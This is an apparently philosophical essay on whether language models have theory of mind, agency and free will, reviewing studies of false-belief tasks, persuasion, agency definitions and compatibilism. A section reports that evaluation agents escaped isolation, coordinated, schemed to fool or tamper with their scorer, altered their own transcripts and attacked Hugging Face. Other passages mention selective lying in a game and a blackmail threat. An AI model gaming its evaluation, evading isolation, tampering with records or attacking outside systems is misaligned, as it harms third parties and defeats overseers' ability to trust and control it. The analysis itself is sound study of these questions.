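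There are states x and y such that bodily damage causes x, x causes y, and y causes nail-biting.

"Pain" is then our name for x, and "anxiety" is our name for y. Someone who had never heard either word could learn from this sentence what both mean in the tiny theory. But she would already have to understand "causes", which the sentence uses without defining. Tiehen concludes that a system with no grasp of causation can't have the concepts of pain, belief or intention. He allows that a machine could have these concepts, since programmers could give it some causal assumptions to start from.

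### Telling someone that it's raining

Suppose your flatmate is leaving the house in sandals and you say "It's raining". On a view that goes back to the philosophers Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson, you intend her to believe that it's raining, and to believe it partly because she recognises this intention. If she had instead noticed your wet umbrella in the hall, she would have formed the same belief, but you wouldn't have told her anything.

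On this view, telling her something requires an intention about her mental states. Tiehen claims that LLMs can't have intentions of this kind because they have no concept of a mental state, but he takes no position on whether they have other intentions. He imagines a "prayer parrot", a chatbot that a church in Murcia uses to answer prayer requests. It writes "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentions a drought. Tiehen grants that these words have their usual meaning, but he thinks the chatbot isn't praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and act on them.

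Other theories of speech acts require less of a speaker. On one, an assertion expresses the speaker's own belief and doesn't have to aim to produce a belief in anyone else. Tiehen admits that a model without theory of mind might be able to make assertions in this sense. Young children are also a problem for his fourth premise. Most three-year-olds fail the Sally task, but a three-year-old who points and shouts "Dog!" seems to be telling us something. Tiehen could answer that the child understands something about beliefs before she understands false ones. In that case, a speaker needs less theory of mind than passing the Sally task requires.

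### Putting yourself in her place

According to simulation theory, the main rival to theory-theory, we understand other people by using our own minds as models of theirs. Suppose your sister has missed the last train home, and you wonder what she will do. You might imagine missing the train yourself, find that you would ring a friend who lives nearby, and expect your sister to do the same. On this view, you don't need a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, just as you can find out whether a shirt will shrink by washing a scrap of the same cloth, without knowing why cloth shrinks.

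If simulation theory is right, Tiehen's second premise is false, and a system could have theory of mind without understanding causes. Tiehen says he will ignore simulation theory, and that readers who reject theory-theory can treat his paper as showing what would follow if theory-theory were true. He also quotes Millière and Buckner on the causal models that humans may have of other minds, and notes that he has cut their suggestion that humans may use simulation too. This is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but it makes his denial about machines depend on a dispute about people that psychologists haven't settled.

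A defender of Tiehen can say that simulation needs some theory as well. If your sister hates asking for favours, you have to know that this will stop her ringing a friend, which sounds like causal knowledge. Simulation theory also doesn't show that LLMs have a theory of mind. Imagining yourself at the station helps you predict what your sister will do because your mind works much like hers. A model can continue a story from almost anyone's point of view, but this is simulation in the relevant sense only if the model has something like beliefs and desires of its own to start from.

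### "Joanna is crying because she is in pain"

Tiehen accepts that the test results, taken at face value, would "demolish" his argument, so he offers another explanation for them. We can't see Joanna's pain, but in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as the word "crying". A model can therefore learn how words for mental states go together with other words, and use those patterns to answer questions without inferring a hidden cause. Tiehen says children would never need a theory of mind if they could see other people's pains as plainly as words on a page.

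This is a better explanation than "It only predicts the next token", because it identifies what the model has and hasn't learned. But Tiehen's sentence also contains the word "because". If a model can learn from text that "pain" goes with "crying", it can also learn that people say pain causes crying. Tiehen may reply that knowing how people use "because" isn't the same as understanding causation. That may be true, but Pearl's point was that correlations leave open what causes what. This reply is much closer to Searle's claim that following rules for handling words is never enough for understanding, and Tiehen explicitly distinguishes Pearl's objection from Searle's.

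Writers also leave much about mental states unstated. "Joanna looked at the clock and reached for her coat" doesn't say that she wants to leave, and a character who says "I'm fine" may be furious. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) notes that learning to deal with things like a speaker's mental states from text alone seems harder than learning grammar, because text gives less direct information about them. Tiehen could extend his proposal to cover words like "clock" and "coat", but then it would amount only to the claim that models learn patterns among words in general. That could be true whether or not they also come to represent what Joanna wants.

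Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that looked for such representations in two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Researchers could use probes to decode from the models' activations what a character believed and, separately, what was true. The probes also worked on tasks they hadn't been trained on, which van Duijn and colleagues take as a sign that the represented beliefs affect what the models do. A second study found that such representations were more reliable in larger models and in models further trained to follow instructions. However, the representation of the character's belief varied with wording that shouldn't matter, while the representation of the facts was fairly stable.

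So these models did better than we would expect if they had learned only which words go with "believes", but they didn't do so reliably. A model could also keep track of what Sally believes without having a theory of what that belief will make her do.

### Apples in a box, films at a festival

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) define theory of mind as Tiehen does, as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, but they treat it as an open question whether a language model has one. They tested for this directly by looking for three features: the language model should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, apply the same principles in different settings, and give predictions and explanations that are consistent with each other. It could have these features without thinking as humans do.

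In their first task, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each contains, and he likes at least one of the fruits. For all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open. They compared its answers with a formula that weighs beliefs, desires and effort roughly as people do, and with simpler formulas that leave some of these out.

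The full formula matched GPT-4o's answers best. It chooses the box 85 per cent of the time, because the walk is worth it only if Jason thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes. But a formula that always chooses the box matched the answers less well, so GPT-4o wasn't just picking whatever was closest.

The second task set the same problem at a film festival. The character can see a film that starts in five minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and he has a belief about which kind each one is. Every fruit problem has a matching film problem, so if GPT-4o applied one general theory to both, the correlation between its two sets of answers should be close to 1. The researchers also told GPT-4o what the character chose and asked it to work out what he believed, what he wanted, or both.

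| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the fruit and film answers |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he wants | 0.18 |
| What he believes and wants | 0.39 |

The third test checked whether GPT-4o agreed with itself. Suppose it hears that Jason, who likes only apples, walked to the basket, and it infers that he thought the box held only oranges. If it then hears that Jason has this belief, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. Muchovej and colleagues used a strict standard and a lenient one. The strict standard applies Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions to calculate what it ought to infer:

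P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and any other facts about the character stay fixed. The lenient standard requires only that the mental state GPT-4o infers would lead it to predict the action it was explaining. GPT-4o met neither standard in either setting.

The comparison between fruit and films is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two tasks aren't quite equivalent. Jason can take an apple from a box that also contains oranges and ignore the oranges, but if a film is half romance, he has to sit through the romance. Someone with a good theory of mind might therefore expect him to wait for the second film, and the study gives no figures for how closely people's answers in the two settings match. The consistency test avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o with itself in a single setting. However, it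 still uses word probabilities to measure GPT-4o's degrees of belief, a method Keeling and Street consider unreliable.

All these results come from one version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which the researchers tested that November. When Muchovej and colleagues first presented the study in 2025, they drew a conclusion only about GPT-4o. The later version of the study extends that conclusion to "current LLMs". They expect other models to perform similarly, but they haven't tested any, and they acknowledge that a future model could develop a theory of mind. Their method could detect this, whereas Tiehen's first premise rules it out in advance for any model that learns in the standard way.

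### Would a mind-reader try to blackmail you?

Another reason Tiehen doubts that LLMs have a theory of mind is that they don't seem to use one. Chatbots have no bodies, but they talk to people constantly. If they understood people, he argues, they should be using that understanding to pursue their goals, by making threats, pleading, asking unprompted questions or trading information for things they want. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it never followed this up. Tiehen says that if LLMs regularly lied or threatened people to get what they wanted, this would be far better evidence of a theory of mind than any test score.

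This expectation combines understanding people with wanting something from them. A good nurse understands her patients and doesn't threaten them. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so a chatbot that understood us well might use that understanding mostly to notice when we were confused and explain things again. If it didn't manipulate us, that would be evidence about its goals or its training, but not necessarily about its theory of mind.

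The evidence that models can influence people when someone asks them to is now much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. After two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, the debaters reached 9.7.

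In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity added about 7 pence.

These results don't show that the AI systems understood the people they were talking to. The researchers had instructed them to persuade and told them what strategy to use, so the systems weren't acting on their own initiative, which Tiehen requires. Their advantage also seems to come from how much they wrote, and writing a lot might persuade people without requiring a theory of mind. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and for both humans and AI systems, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds. When the researchers limited the AI to the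 length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

The results don't count against AI systems having a theory of mind either. The human debaters had a theory of mind, and they didn't beat the AI when speed and length were equal. Perhaps this kind of persuasion requires very little understanding of the other person, or the AI had something that worked as well as a theory of mind. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't design their experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

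### What the other player doesn't know

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target lacks some of the facts. It will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns the right two facts, but a different one if it learns them all. The persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants, then decide which facts to reveal. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts.

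OpenAI's o3 won 6 per cent of these games, which is no better than chance, and people won 29 per cent. o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. But when the researchers told the persuaders in advance what the program knew and wanted, o3 won 65 per cent of the games and people won 22 per cent. In a later experiment, the targets were people with their own opinions. o3 did about as well as human persuaders when it had to find out what the targets thought, and better when it already had this information.

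Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of a causal theory of mind and persuaded people by other means. They admit that weak planning, weak memory or the program's unhelpful way of talking could also explain o3's failure with the program. o3's success when it knew the program's beliefs and values also deserves some weight. Choosing which facts to reveal to a particular listener seems to be part of what theory of mind is for, even if o3 was bad at finding out what the listener thought.

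Newer models have done better on a different game. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models released since May 2024. The model reads that players put objects in containers, move them, and leave or enter the room. It can then tell another player something, ask for information, or do nothing. Telling or asking loses half a point. Next, one player has to name what is in a container, and a right answer scores a point for that player's team. The model should tell its teammate what is in the container if the teammate left before someone swapped the objects, but do nothing if the teammate already knows.

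The descriptions of events don't say what anyone believes, and the model has to choose an action instead of finishing a sentence about beliefs, so Tiehen's explanation in terms of mental words applies less well here. When models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some recent models matched the human players at judging what others knew, though there were only ten humans. These models were less accurate when there were more changes in what the players knew, but extra events that changed nobody's knowledge made little difference, as we would expect if the models were keeping track of the players' knowledge.

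Ackerman also reports that models that could reason before responding readily lied to opponents, and were better than the others at saving their lies for opponents who would otherwise have given the right answer. A false statement alone is poor evidence of theory of mind, but lying selectively in this way depends on what the listener knows. It is a modest example of the goal-directed deception Tiehen asked for. But the game supplied the goal and the opponent, so the result doesn't show that models look for chances to deceive people.

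When they had to answer at once, even the newest models couldn't reliably tell that they themselves had left the room too early to know what was in the container, though some could tell this about a teammate. The human players did about equally well on both. These results don't fit the idea that the models understand other players by putting themselves in their place, because we would then expect their own case to be the easiest.

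## Agency: when a system counts as acting

The models in Ackerman's game chose whether to speak, ask or lie. Whether these choices count as actions depends on how we define agency. Some definitions include chess programs, while others include only people and perhaps a few intelligent animals.

Three systems will show how the definitions differ. The first is the thermostat set to 20 degrees. The second is a program that learned a video game by reinforcement learning. It played repeatedly while an algorithm adjusted its weights towards higher scores, and then the developers froze the weights. The third is the coding agent, which can now work for hours with tools and saved notes.

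On the least demanding definition, an agent is anything whose behaviour we can usefully explain by attributing a goal to it, as in Dennett's intentional stance. The game-player and the coding agent clearly qualify. The thermostat is borderline, because the rule for its switch explains its behaviour just as well.

### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a rock to show what this definition can miss. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe completely stops the water, but it isn't trying to, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

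They illustrate their test with a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The mouse can head left or right, but the ground is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. It heads right, but so would a clockwork mouse that always turned right. The test distinguishes the two in four steps:

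1. List the variables, which are the way the mouse heads, where it lands and whether it gets the cheese. For each one, identify the rule behind it: how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese tends to be.
2. Change one rule at a time, let the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and see whether it chooses differently. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should head left. If the cheese stays on the right but the mouse now slips three-quarters of the time, it should also head left, because that has become the likelier way to end up on the right.
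3. Disconnect the mouse's choice from its effects, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whichever way it heads. If it then stops responding to changes in the cheese, it had been responding because of what its choice would achieve, so the choice counts as a decision.
4. Find out what the mouse values for its own sake. If landing on the right square no longer helps it to get the cheese, it should stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. Nothing in the example comes after the cheese, so the cheese is its goal.

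Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose what is best for them and never change their behaviour without a reason. Real agents don't always behave this way, so the procedure can provide good evidence of agency but can't prove it.

The thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. If someone swaps the left and right controls of a game, a trained game-playing program will generally keep pressing the old buttons, whereas a program still in training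 would learn the new ones. The training process is therefore an agent, but the program it produces usually isn't.

Kenton and colleagues don't say how the test applies to language models. The coding agent's weights are also fixed, but the harness shows it the results of its actions, and a user can tell it that the "save" command now deletes files. It can then use a different command, much as a person would. It therefore seems to pass the test for many changes that it can find out about during a task. However, language models also change their behaviour when someone merely rewords a prompt, and the proof rules out this kind of change without a reason.

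*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises *Discovering Agents* for never defining what makes something a rule rather than an ordinary variable. A modeller can draw the same situation either way, and the procedure finds an agent in one drawing but not in the other. The 2024 paper also objects that nobody can apply the procedure in practice. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to automate the search for agents, but they weaken the underlying idea less, because a real mouse would follow the cheese however we drew the diagram.

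### Fetching the key first

The philosopher Patrick Butlin is more interested in how a system came to behave as it does. His paper *Machine learning, functions and goals* contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns to match given inputs to given outputs. An image classifier's label for one photo doesn't affect which photo comes next. But when a system learns to play a video game through reinforcement learning, each move affects what it faces afterwards, and training rewards the total score. The system can therefore learn to make a detour for a key that is worth no points but opens a door to a room full of them. The key has instrumental value, meaning that it is useful for getting something else.

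Butlin defines an agent as a system whose behaviour can be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. The system must be able to change in response to information about its goals, so that its outputs become more likely to achieve them over several steps. The thermostat doesn't qualify because it learns nothing, and its designers supplied all the knowledge behind its behaviour. The game-player qualifies even after training has ended, because what it learned about keys explains why it fetches them. Butlin and Kenton therefore disagree about the trained game-player, and we can't rank all the definitions from easiest to hardest to meet.

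*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises what Butlin later said about four kinds of language model system. A basic chatbot is a borderline case of agency, because it isn't clear whether it learns systematically enough from the text it is given. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences qualifies as an agent, although its training rewards single replies rather than whole conversations. The characters in Smallville, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants run by a language model, also qualify. They store memories and draw lessons from them, and one whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party invited the others and organised it. The clearest case is Reflexion, an agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to do better. A coding agent that reads its test results and revises its plan is similar.

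### The man who turns on radios

Butlin doesn't conclude that any of these systems wants anything. He relies on the philosopher Warren Quinn's 1993 example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds, though he sees no value in having it on. Radioman reliably acts towards a goal, but he doesn't seem to desire it in the way that people usually desire things.

Butlin adds two conditions for desire. First, the system must use its goals in practical reasoning, selecting actions through a process whose function is to find actions that serve those goals. We don't know whether language models acquired such a process while learning to predict text. Second, the system must acquire and revise its goals in ways that tend to make them fit together. For example, someone who keeps failing to become both a surgeon and a concert pianist may get frustrated and give up one of those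 goals. The Smallville characters don't meet the second condition, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

A question raised in the slides is whether Butlin has independent grounds for the second condition or chose it to get the verdict he wanted. Quinn's example counts in Butlin's favour because it is much older than language agents. But the condition may describe how desires usually develop rather than what they are. If a woman woke up after an operation with a sudden craving for pistachios, she would want pistachios, even if the craving had nothing to do with her other aims.

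### Five ways to be more of an agent

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung scores systems on five dimensions instead of setting a single threshold, but he requires at least minimal goal-directedness for any agency at all. Bacteria and chess programs meet this requirement, but a pocket calculator doesn't because there is no state that it keeps seeking out.

The second dimension is autonomy, the ability to start acting without being prompted and to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. The game-player does better here than ChatGPT, which does nothing until someone types a message. The third is efficacy, the ability to affect the world without anyone else intervening. The game-player has little efficacy because it affects only a virtual world. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, also have diminished agency on this dimension,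 though not on the others. The fourth is planning, which must involve some learned sense of what will be useful later.

Dung calls the last dimension intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. He thinks a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or reject them. He attributes this ability to humans and perhaps to some intelligent animals. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness by definition, but Dung leaves open whether some kinds of agency turn out to need it.

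In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) makes agency one of his conditions for being a person. On his first description, a system is an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. On his second, it is an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in a range of general environments. A chess program fits the first description better than the second, because we can usefully describe it as wanting to protect its queen, but it can only play chess. Ward nevertheless thinks the two descriptions are essentially equivalent.

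Ward's second description shows why the game-player is hard to compare with a language model. The game-player has a coherent goal but can pursue it only in its game. A language model can work on almost any task, but an irrelevant detail in its prompt may change what it does.

| What agency requires | Thermostat | Finished game-player | Current LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that usefully explains its behaviour | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
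| Adapting when its actions have different effects (Kenton) | No, unless we include its designers | Usually no, unless we include its training | Yes for many changes that it can discover during a task |
| Sensitivity to instrumental value (Butlin) | No | Yes | Yes, most clearly if it learns from its own attempts |
| Robust pursuit of coherent goals in general environments (Ward) | No | No, because its abilities are too narrow | Partly, because its range is wide but its goals may be unstable |
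| Reflecting on its reasons and endorsing or rejecting them (Dung's highest dimension) | No | No | Not established |

The table leaves out the enactive definition, which requires a system to sustain itself. None of the three systems meets this requirement. The table also leaves out desire, because Butlin doesn't require an agent to have desires.

### Still a passive tool?

Millière and Buckner, drawing on Butlin and Dung, judge that LLM-based systems are "more like passive tools than self-initiating actors", mainly because they wait for prompts and don't directly interact with the physical world. This is a fair description of a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

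It fits the coding agent less well. Someone has to give the agent its first instruction, but it may then work for hours without another. Dung distinguishes between a person *in* the loop, who carries out what the system suggests, and a person *on* the loop, who only supervises. A chatbot that recommends a command needs a person in the loop to run it, while an agent that runs the command itself needs at most a person on the loop. The agent still has no hands, but it affects the world when it deletes a company's records.

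*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) observes that AI development increasingly relies on systems that can act on the world and with other agents, which passive systems can't do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and the conditions under which it works. The term is useful because something can be a tool without being passive. A guide dog, for example, actively works for its owner's purposes.

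### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

An incident in July 2026 is striking evidence that LLM agents can pursue goals over many steps. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of those agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

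The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those whose tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the evaluation. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer and disqualify them for cheating. The investigators understand that OpenAI had never included such a check. The agents began several large projects to fool or tamper with the scorer. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and some others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

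Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They base this on the messages and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The attack also grew out of the projects aimed at the scorer, and stealing answers would have been of little use because the agents could already produce them.

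This explanation uses the intentional stance, and the agents' false belief makes the case unusually clear. Someone who knew only how the evaluation really worked would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop. To predict that they would carry on, you had to know what they believed about the scorer, just as you have to know where Sally thinks her marble is to predict where she will look for it.

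Kenton's test also applies to this explanation. If the agents attacked the company *in order to* learn about the scorer, we would expect them to have lost interest if they had found out that the attack could teach them nothing. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, which is some evidence that their behaviour depended on what their actions could achieve. A better test would be to repeat the evaluation under secure conditions, tell some of the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the answer, and see whether they abandon the projects.

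Many of the agents' steps were useful only because of what they made possible later, which is what Butlin means by instrumental value. The explanation doesn't depend on the agents having desires in his richer sense, or on their being conscious or alive.

The evidence has weaknesses beyond the usual doubts about a model's written reasoning. The agents had tampered with their own records, and the investigators found small alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The messages are better evidence than the private reasoning, because other agents acted on them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from the main coordinator.

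The setting was also unusual. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board, and those that did included copies of an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The incident shows what such agents can do, not how the coding agent usually behaves, but a system that can do this should not be called passive.

One of the investigators also wrote about the incident for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader of a republished version offered a simpler explanation. The agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This would count against the idea that the agents had a hidden ambition of their own, but they would still meet Butlin's definition of agency, which requires pursuing things because they help with a task.

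### Did the goals belong to someone else?

A critic may say that the goal of passing came from the prompt, from training or from the software around the model, so the agents were only carrying out other people's purposes. The slides describe a test that helps with this objection. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini propose that a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. For example, a marionette can move just like a person, but it has no mind, because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about its movements explain each one.

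A system isn't acting if someone else controls its every move, as would have been the case in July if an engineer had typed the agents' every command. But the agents were acting outside the scope of their tasks, and their reasoning shows that they recognised this. OpenAI's wish to measure hacking skills explains why the evaluation took place, but not why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The absence of outside control isn't enough for agency, though, since nobody controls a leaf blowing across a road either.

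The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning encouraged such behaviour. If they did, training would explain why the agents tried so hard to pass. We would still need to mention that goal and their beliefs about the scorer to explain why they took one step and not another.

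Training could also have produced something less than a goal. Dung distinguishes behaviour guided by the value of an outcome from habit, which continues because it has paid off before. Psychologists separate the two in animals by making the outcome less valuable. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing it after the food has been made to disagree with it, and this suggests a habit. Researchers could similarly tell an agent halfway through a task that its score no longer matters. If it went on trying to fool the scorer, habit would be a better explanation than any goal it got from the prompt. (Another possibility is that it didn't believe them.)

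### Which thing is the agent?

Ward asks whether, if GPT-4 were a person, copies of its weights would be separate people or the same person. Agency raises a similar problem, because we could call the model the agent, or one running instance of it, or the whole system, including its tools, its memory and the other instances it works with.

The weights alone are a poor candidate for the system that acts, because they do nothing until someone runs them. In July, about 1,200 agents ran on a handful of models, so many of them must have had the same weights. Yet they did different jobs and knew different things. Some warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task, because they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen it. One agent decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on LessWrong's copy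 of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. We have to talk about individual running instances, together with the tools and notes each one used, to say which agents warned, attacked or refused.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that an instance is stable enough for this. They argue that language models remain unpredictable even with added memory and tools, so we shouldn't treat these systems as normal agents that can sustain coherent goals. The projects in July lasted for days, which suggests that this unpredictability doesn't always prevent sustained goals. But the shared messages may have done more than any single agent's memory to keep those projects going, in which case the stable goal belonged at least partly to the group.

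Whether the group was itself an agent depends on the definition of agency. Kenton's test could apply, because we can ask whether the group would have changed its plans if the attack had been pointless. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would presumably say that the group had no mind of its own. They deny that Microsoft has a mind, since its employees' beliefs explain what it does, and the same reasoning would apply to a group of 700 agents.

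For practical purposes, the whole system often matters most. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) treats agency as a property of the system that is independent of its intelligence, and proposes measuring and controlling it directly. This explains why preventing agents from contacting one another can be a useful precaution. If the agents in July had been unable to do so, each would have been just as intelligent, but none could have called on hundreds of others for help.

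## Free will: alternatives, control and the source of goals

Someone can accept that the agents in July were acting and still deny that they acted freely. The usual reason is that a computer only follows its program, so it could never have done anything else.

OpenAI's engineers didn't write instructions telling the July agents to attack Hugging Face. But once we fix a model's weights, its input and any random numbers it uses, only one output can follow. Something similar may be true of people. According to determinism, the laws of nature and the state of the world in the distant past together allow only one future. If determinism is true and you had coffee this morning, then, given that past, you were never going to have tea.

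Incompatibilists think that nobody in a deterministic world would be free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments for this. One is that you act freely only if you could have done otherwise, which determinism rules out. The other is that you act freely only if you are the ultimate source of your action, but if determinism is true, the conditions that guaranteed your action existed before you were born. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, think that we are free and conclude that determinism is false. Others conclude that nobody is free. Compatibilists think that we can have free will even if determinism is true, and in a recent survey almost 60 per cent of philosophers said they were compatibilists.

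A sceptic who denies that a machine has free will because "it only follows its program" should therefore deny free will to people as well, if determinism is true. A libertarian can reply that human brains aren't deterministic, but nobody has shown that they differ from computers in a way that gives us more control. A compatibilist who thinks that people are free and machines aren't has to point to some difference other than determinism.

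Early compatibilists said that you could have done otherwise if you would have done so had you wanted to. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy or a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have taken the blond one if she had wanted to, but it was never a real option for her. Similarly, a model that developers have trained never to want to discuss bombs might discuss them if it wanted to, but that doesn't make discussing them a real option for it.

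### List's three conditions

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a compatibilist test that machines could pass and that doesn't require consciousness. A system has free will if it acts towards goals based on beliefs and desires, sometimes has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. A burglar who planned the break-in meets these conditions, but a sleepwalker who breaks a neighbour's window doesn't.

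List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we need them to explain its behaviour. In his first draft, treating the system as a choosing agent had to be "explanatorily indispensable". By March 2025 he asked only for "good explanatory reasons" to do so, a weaker requirement. He still excludes the thermostat and the chess computer. A rule that gives one move for each position explains the chess computer just as well without mentioning choice. If treating a system as a choosing agent explains its behaviour well, he regards that as evidence of free will, but not necessarily as the criterion for it.

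Control requires that a system's beliefs or goals make the difference to what it does. If the coding agent opens the date function's file because it believes the function is faulty, it should be true that it wouldn't have opened the file without that belief, and that it would open it again with the same belief in a similar situation. The second condition is harder for language models to meet. If a trivial change of wording makes an agent with the same belief do something else, the belief has less control over its behaviour than explaining the action by the belief suggests.

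List thinks that explaining an action by beliefs and desires assumes that the agent had alternatives. When political scientists explain why someone voted for one party, they assume that she could have voted for another. But it is not obvious how a system can have alternatives if its hardware allows only one next step.

### A fork in the road

List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose a simple agent wants the tests to pass and believes that the date function is at fault. Two physical states, A and B, both fit that description. From A, the agent always rewrites the function, while from B it always corrects the dates before they reach the function. Each physical state therefore allows only one action, but if we describe the agent only by what it believes and wants, either action can follow. A real agent has vastly more physical states, but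 List likewise argues that determinism at the physical level doesn't carry over to the level of beliefs and desires.

A critic will say that the agent is actually in state A, so it can only rewrite the function. List can reply that the same is true of your choice of coffee. When we say that you could have had tea, we mean that tea was possible given what you believed, wanted and were able to do, not given the position of every atom in your brain. Incompatibilists require alternatives that remain possible even when we hold everything fixed, including the atoms. So the two sides mean different things by "could", but they also disagree about which kind of "could" a person needs to deserve blame.

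List's condition of having alternatives is easy to meet. Even a coin meets it, since the description "someone tossed it" leaves open how the coin will land, even if physics doesn't. Coins lack free will because they fail the other two conditions, goals and control.

They also explain why List rejects unpredictability as a test of free will. List never drinks alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it. A roulette wheel is much harder to predict, but it doesn't make choices.

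Some compatibilists don't require alternatives at all. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone can be responsible for an action even if a hidden device would have forced him to do it had he been about to decide against it. We can build a similar case for a machine. Suppose a company installs a filter that replaces any false report from its coding agent with a true one. The agent reports truthfully that a test has failed, and the filter does nothing. No false report could have reached the user, but the true one was still the agent's doing. (The agent could at least have *tried* to lie, and defenders of alternatives think that this is the alternative that matters.)

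### Rolling dice

Language models usually have a source of randomness. Suppose the coding agent is deciding what to do about a failing test, and the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to "delete" as the next word and 30 per cent to "repair". The software draws a random number and picks a word according to those odds. A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "delete" rises to about 84 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 60 per cent. The software can also skip the draw and always pick the most likely word, or exclude unlikely words before drawing.

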